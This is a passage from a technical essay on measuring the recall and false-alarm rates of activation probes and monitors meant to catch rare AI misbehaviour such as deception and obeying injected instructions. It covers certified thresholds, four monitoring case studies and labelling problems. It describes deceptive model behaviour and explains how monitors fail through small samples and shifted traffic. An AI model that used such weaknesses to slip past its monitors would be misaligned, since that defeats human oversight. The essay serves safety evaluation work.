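| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many positives.

A probe that catches nothing in a test may still have some recall. If its true recall is r, it misses all of n positives with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. For n = 38, this probability falls to 5% when r = 1 − 0.05^(1/38), or 7.6%, so catching 0 of 38 rules out only a recall above 7.6%, with 95% confidence. For larger samples with no catches, this upper bound is close to 3 / n. By the same calculation, a probe that catches 10 of 10 could still have a true recall as low as 74%.

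Random sampling is a slow way to find positives. If 0.1% of conversations are deceptive, someone would have to label about 100,000 conversations to find 100 deceptive ones. At five minutes each, that is more than 8,000 hours of reading, or about four years of full-time work.

Reading only the conversations that the probe flags takes much less work, but it can't measure recall. In the worked example, the ten missed cases are among the 98,911 conversations that the probe didn't flag. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of those at random and find no deception. Up to 0.3% of the unflagged conversations could still be deceptive. That would be 296 missed cases against 90 caught, so recall could be as low as 23%. To show that recall is at least 80%, reviewers would need to read about 13,000 unflagged conversations without finding a deceptive one. This would probably fail, because a sample of that size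 would contain one missed case on average.

### Negatives and certified thresholds

Negatives are easier to collect, but measuring a low FPR takes many of them. If a probe flags 3 of 300 negatives, its measured FPR is 1%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 2.9%. At 0.1% prevalence and 90% recall, precision could then be anywhere from 3% to 21%.

If a team sets its threshold so that exactly 1% of the test negatives exceed it, the true FPR will be above 1% about half the time. The team can instead choose a stricter threshold, called a certified threshold, that keeps the true FPR under 1% with 95% confidence. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) describes how to find one by sorting the negatives' scores and picking a score that ranks high enough.

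The minimum number of negatives follows from the strictest threshold that the list can supply:

1. The strictest choice is the highest score among the m negatives in the sample.
2. Write α for the cap. The true FPR at this threshold is above α only if all m negatives scored below the level that a share α of all negatives exceed.
3. Each negative scores below that level with probability 1 − α, so if the negatives are independent, all m do so with probability (1 − α)^m.
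4. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%, which gives m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

This minimum sample size applies however good the probe is. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) has the same condition and notes that it holds even for a score that separates the two classes. In *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), a sample below the minimum gives an infinite threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

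A weaker guarantee needs fewer negatives. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the 95% guarantee with one that keeps the FPR under the cap α only on average, over all the samples a team might have drawn. The average guarantee needs at least 1 / α − 1 negatives.

| Cap on FPR | Minimum negatives, average guarantee | Minimum negatives, 95% confidence |
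|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

A guarantee that holds on average can still fail for a particular threshold. For example, a team that uses the highest of 99 scores as its threshold has a 37% chance of a true FPR above 1%. In experiments on faulty maths solutions, the average guarantee let monitors catch more failures than the stronger guarantee did, because it allowed a less strict threshold. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the stronger guarantee when a single violation would have serious consequences and there is enough data.

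Having only the minimum number of negatives also lowers recall, because the threshold has to be the highest negative score in the sample. With more negatives, the team can let a few of them exceed the threshold. The table shows the effect for a certified 1% cap and the probe in the worked example, assuming that the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal spread.

| Negatives | False alarms allowed in the sample | Average true FPR | Recall at that FPR |
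|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 89% |
| No limit | 1% | 1% | 90% |

Going from 299 negatives to 10,000 gains eight percentage points of recall without any change to the probe.

### What counts as one negative

All these figures assume that negatives are independent and that each can raise at most one alarm. But an agent's task may contain dozens of steps, and the team that reviews alarms usually cares how many tasks it has to look at. If a safe task has n independent opportunities for a false alarm, each with probability p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

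| FPR per opportunity | 5 opportunities | 10 opportunities | 20 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

In practice, the opportunities for a false alarm within a task aren't independent, because a task that looks suspicious at one step often looks suspicious at the next. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* shows that with a 5% FPR at each of ten opportunities, the rate per task can range from 5%, if the false alarms always fall on the same tasks, to 50%, if no two fall on the same task. So a rate per token or per turn can't be converted into a rate per task without knowing how the false alarms are spread across tasks.

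The solution is to calibrate on whole tasks. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever any step's score crosses the threshold, it flags exactly those tasks whose highest score crosses it. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore record the highest score in each successful run and choose the threshold from those maxima. This works regardless of how the steps within a run depend on each other. To certify that false alarms occur on at most 1% of harmless tasks, 299 such tasks are enough, even if each has a hundred steps.

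The tasks must still be independent. Suppose a test set has 1,000 honest conversations, with ten rewordings of each of 100 prompts. If false alarms on rewordings of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for FPR is as wide as it would be with about 180 independent conversations. Agent benchmarks often have this structure. The SHADE-Arena results in *Telling FIBS* come from 700 runs of only 14 scenarios, and the intervals treat each run as independent. If runs of the same scenario behave much alike, the number of independent cases is closer to 14, which is too few to certify even a 10% cap. BashArena is better in this respect, with 3,140 runs of 628 tasks.

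### Four monitors under a certified cap

Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud, the author of *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied these rules to four monitoring problems. In each one, Gao compared a monitor that reads activations, a monitor that reads only visible information such as the text, and a joint monitor that combines the two. Separate data set the thresholds, with 95% confidence, for caps of 5% and 10%. The four problems were:

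- **High-stakes requests**, using the data of McKenzie and colleagues.
- **Refusals**, where the monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request before it writes anything.
- **Injected instructions**, where an agent reads a tool's output that contains an attacker's instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. The benchmark is AgentDojo.
- **Office software**, where the monitor predicts before each click whether an agent will fail at a task in a customer-management program.

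The table gives the results for the joint monitors.

| Problem | Independent negatives for the threshold | AUROC | Recall, 5% cap | Recall, 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Injected instructions | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |
| Office software | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

The first row partly shows the effect of a small sample. With 69 negatives, the 5% threshold had to be the highest negative score, and the joint monitor's FPR on the test data was only 0.7%. More negatives would have allowed a lower threshold and higher recall. They would have helped less with refusals, where there were already enough negatives (372) for 11 to exceed the threshold.

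The office-software monitor had too few negatives to set any threshold. Its tasks came from templates, and Gao counted templates rather than runs because runs of the same template aren't independent. There were 23 templates, but capping the false-positive rate (FPR) at 10% required 29, and capping it at 5% required 59. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, which gave it an FPR of zero that Gao rightly refuses to count as a success. Counting individual clicks would have hidden the shortage, because the test runs alone contained 2,237.

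The most striking results are for injected instructions, where the agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt crossed the threshold, and as a catch if any unsafe attempt did. One version of the monitor, which averaged activations over the whole prompt, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% cap. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the AUROC compares single attempts while the recall counts cases. The main version, which read only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.80 when measured by case and caught two of the 38.

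At the 10% cap, the main version raised false alarms on 14 of 75 negative cases (18.7%), and the joint monitor on 15 (20%). The 95% interval for the main version is 10.6% to 29.3%, entirely above the cap. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so the two sets probably differed. They used different user tasks, and if cases built on the same task tend to score alike, the 100 calibration cases also carried less information than 100 independent ones. The text-based monitor had a false positive rate of 20% too, so the problem isn't specific to monitors that use activations. A certificate accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample, but only if later traffic comes from the same distribution as that sample.

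With so few positives, recall also depended heavily on chance. When Gao used only one of the ten attempts for each case and reset the threshold, the text-based monitor's recall at the 10% cap ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which attempt was used. At the 5% cap, only four of the ten choices left enough negatives to set a threshold. Both of the text-based monitor's false alarms at the 5% cap came from tasks in the messaging app Slack. Its FPR on those tasks was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall, but the Slack figure is based on only 14 cases.

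Adding activations to the text-based monitor did help on the first two problems. At the 5% cap, it raised recall for high-stakes requests from 38% to 64%, a gain of 26 percentage points (interval 15 to 43). For refusals, the gain was 11 points (interval 8 to 14). Some of the refusal requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain was still 8 points on the 762 that didn't. At the 10% cap, the gains were smaller, and the interval for high-stakes requests included zero. Activations didn't improve recall for injected instructions at either cap.

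None of the monitors met Gao's requirement of 80% recall at both caps. Gao chose that figure for the project, and a lower recall could still be useful if reviews are cheap, but the study didn't measure the cost of reviews or blocked actions. Both agent problems used a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and activations from one layer. The injected-instruction test had 38 positives, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. The four problems show that a monitor can fail because there are too few negatives, because there is too little separation among the highest scores, or because the traffic has changed, and that AUROC doesn't distinguish between these causes. They aren't a random sample of monitoring tasks, so they can't show how often activation monitors fail.

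### Training on a handful of positives

Developers often have to divide scarce positive examples between training and testing. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, presented at a 2025 workshop, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied how few a probe needs for training. Their two tasks were recognising spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b and recognising dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs.

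For each number of positives, they trained probes once with an equal number of negatives and once with all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK). In the loss for the linear probes, they gave the two classes equal total weight so that the negatives didn't outweigh the positives. The table shows how much the extra negatives improved the five best types of probe on average.

| Task and number of positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% FPR |
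|---|---|---|
| Spam, 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| MASK, 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Spam, 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| MASK, 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |

Extra negatives take almost no effort to collect, so these gains are useful, but they didn't clearly extend to a new kind of data. When probes trained on 1 to 10 spam emails were tested on spam text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points. The tests were also easier than real monitoring. Spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model classified correctly, which removed many hard cases.

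They tested every probe on equal numbers of positives and negatives so that, they explain, imbalance in the training data wouldn't skew the results. But neither AUROC nor recall at 1% FPR needs a balanced test set, and discarding negatives makes the estimates of both less certain. Suppose a developer has 100 positives and 10,000 negatives. The table compares a balanced test set with one that keeps all the examples, using a threshold that flags 1% of the negatives.

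| | Balanced | All negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives | 100 | 10,000 |
| Negatives above the threshold | 1 | 100 |
| 95% interval for true FPR | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

On the balanced set, the threshold depends on a single honest conversation. The probe in the worked example would have a recall of about 76% at an FPR of 0.2% and about 98% at an FPR of 5.4%, so the reported "recall at 1% FPR" could be almost anywhere between 76% and 98%. Tyagi and Heimersheim reduced this noise by averaging over several random splits, but keeping the negatives that balancing discards would reduce it more.

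Ten positive examples may be enough to train a useful probe, but showing that it is useful takes more. If a developer has only 20 in total, moving one from the test set to the training set slightly improves the probe but weakens the evidence that it works.

### When the labels are wrong

So far we have assumed that every label is correct. But a labeller who marks 0.1% of the honest conversations in the worked example as deceptive adds about 100 wrong "deceptive" labels to the 100 correct ones. These are the same kind of error as the ecologists' fallacious presences.

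The probe's true recall is 90%, but its measured recall depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the labeller. If its mistakes are unrelated, it flags 90 of the real positives and about one of the false ones, which gives a measured recall of 46%. If it makes the same mistakes, it may flag all the false ones as well, which gives 95%. A larger test set would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct the error.

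A label error rate that is harmless in a balanced dataset can make most positive labels wrong when the concept is rare. *Telling FIBS* uses a balanced dataset, in which half the transcripts include a falsehood. It checked the labels against the judgement of a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, and estimated that 0.74% were wrong, with an interval of 0.57% to 0.99%. If the errors fall evenly on both classes, fewer than one in a hundred positive labels is wrong. If a labeller made the same share of errors on traffic where only 0.1% of transcripts include a falsehood, only about one in eight positive labels would be correct.

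Rereading the conversations labelled positive fixes much of this problem, and there are only about 200 of them to reread, instead of 100,000. The second reader has to be independent of the first, since a language model asked twice tends to repeat its mistakes. Rereading the labelled positives can't recover positives that the first labeller missed.

Labellers need testing too, and the same arithmetic applies. To show that it wrongly marks fewer than 0.1% of negatives as positive, a labeller must label 2,995 known negatives without a mistake. In practice, the checks are far smaller. Hopkins and colleagues compared five models with one human annotator on about ten examples of each kind of lie, then chose GPT-5 as their judge. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on all ten cases of sycophancy and on six of ten cases from deception games. When it reviewed the original labels, it changed 46% of those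 for "self-sycophancy", in which a model defends its own earlier output against the evidence.

### Deception that nobody can label

Careful reading would fix some of these errors, but not all of them. Smith and colleagues describe three obstacles to labelling strategic deception.

Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without planning to change what they believe, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be doing something similar. A transcript alone doesn't show whether a model is acting on what it thinks the user believes. To find out, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as it would if the model were following a plan.

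Role-play is another obstacle. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Secret Service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer, but added stage directions about its posture and expression, as if writing fiction. Smith and colleagues asked four models whether such prompts were likely in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The researchers acknowledge that the question may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were.

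The last obstacle is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. A researcher who assumed that Gemini still believed it was Gemini would label these answers as lies, but they may have been honest.

*Telling FIBS* avoids part of the problem by labelling knowing falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. The paper accepts three kinds of evidence for what a model believes:

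- The conversation itself contains clear evidence, such as a tool result that contradicts the model's claim.
- The model gives a different answer when researchers remove the pressure to lie.
- The model's training required it to learn the fact.

The training data relies on the first kind and on well-known facts, so the labels don't depend on which model is speaking. This makes large datasets possible and the labels easy for others to check. However, the target is no longer deception, because it leaves out true statements that mislead and includes falsehoods told without any wish to mislead. Smith and colleagues had earlier thought this approach promising, but they pointed out that fiction and changed beliefs make it hard to label knowing falsehoods too.

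Another option is to label a response deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but incomplete. This method labels a deceptive response honest if the model doesn't write down its intention, so the test can't show whether a probe catches such responses, and it counts any that the probe does catch as false alarms.

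### Synthetic positives

Researchers who can't find enough real positives can have a language model write synthetic ones. The supply is nearly unlimited, and the labels are fairly reliable because the model was told what to produce. But the synthetic examples may not resemble real ones.

Tyagi and Heimersheim measured how much synthetic examples help in training. They gave GPT-4o mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked it for new, different ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised recall at 1% FPR by about 10 points for the five best types of probe, roughly as much as doubling the number of real emails. Performance got worse with ten or twenty times as many, especially when there were very few real emails to start from, probably because the probes had begun to learn GPT-4o mini's writing style. When the researchers read the synthetic emails, they found some very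 similar to each other, even though the software had rejected exact duplicates. They expect this to be a bigger problem for misalignment, where the misaligned model itself might be the only system able to write realistic examples.

Synthetic positives are riskier in a test set than in a training set. If they mislead the training, a test on real cases will show it, but there is no such check when the test itself is made of synthetic cases. Zhang and colleagues used their synthetic dialogues, based on 12 scenario templates, only for training. They measured recall on real runs, which is why they had so few positives to count.

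A large synthetic test can also look far more precise than it is. Catching 900 of 1,000 synthetic cases gives a confidence interval of 88% to 92%, but it applies only to cases that the same writer would produce from the same instructions. If all 1,000 came from 12 templates, the interval is too narrow even for those cases.

A few real cases can be enough to show that a probe does worse on real data than on synthetic data. If a probe catches 90% of 1,000 synthetic deceptive conversations but misses three of five real ones, its developer has good reason to doubt that it catches 90% of real ones. A probe that did would miss three or more out of five less than 1% of the time. Catching all five would be much weaker evidence for the 90% figure, because a probe with a recall of only 55% would do that about one time in twenty.
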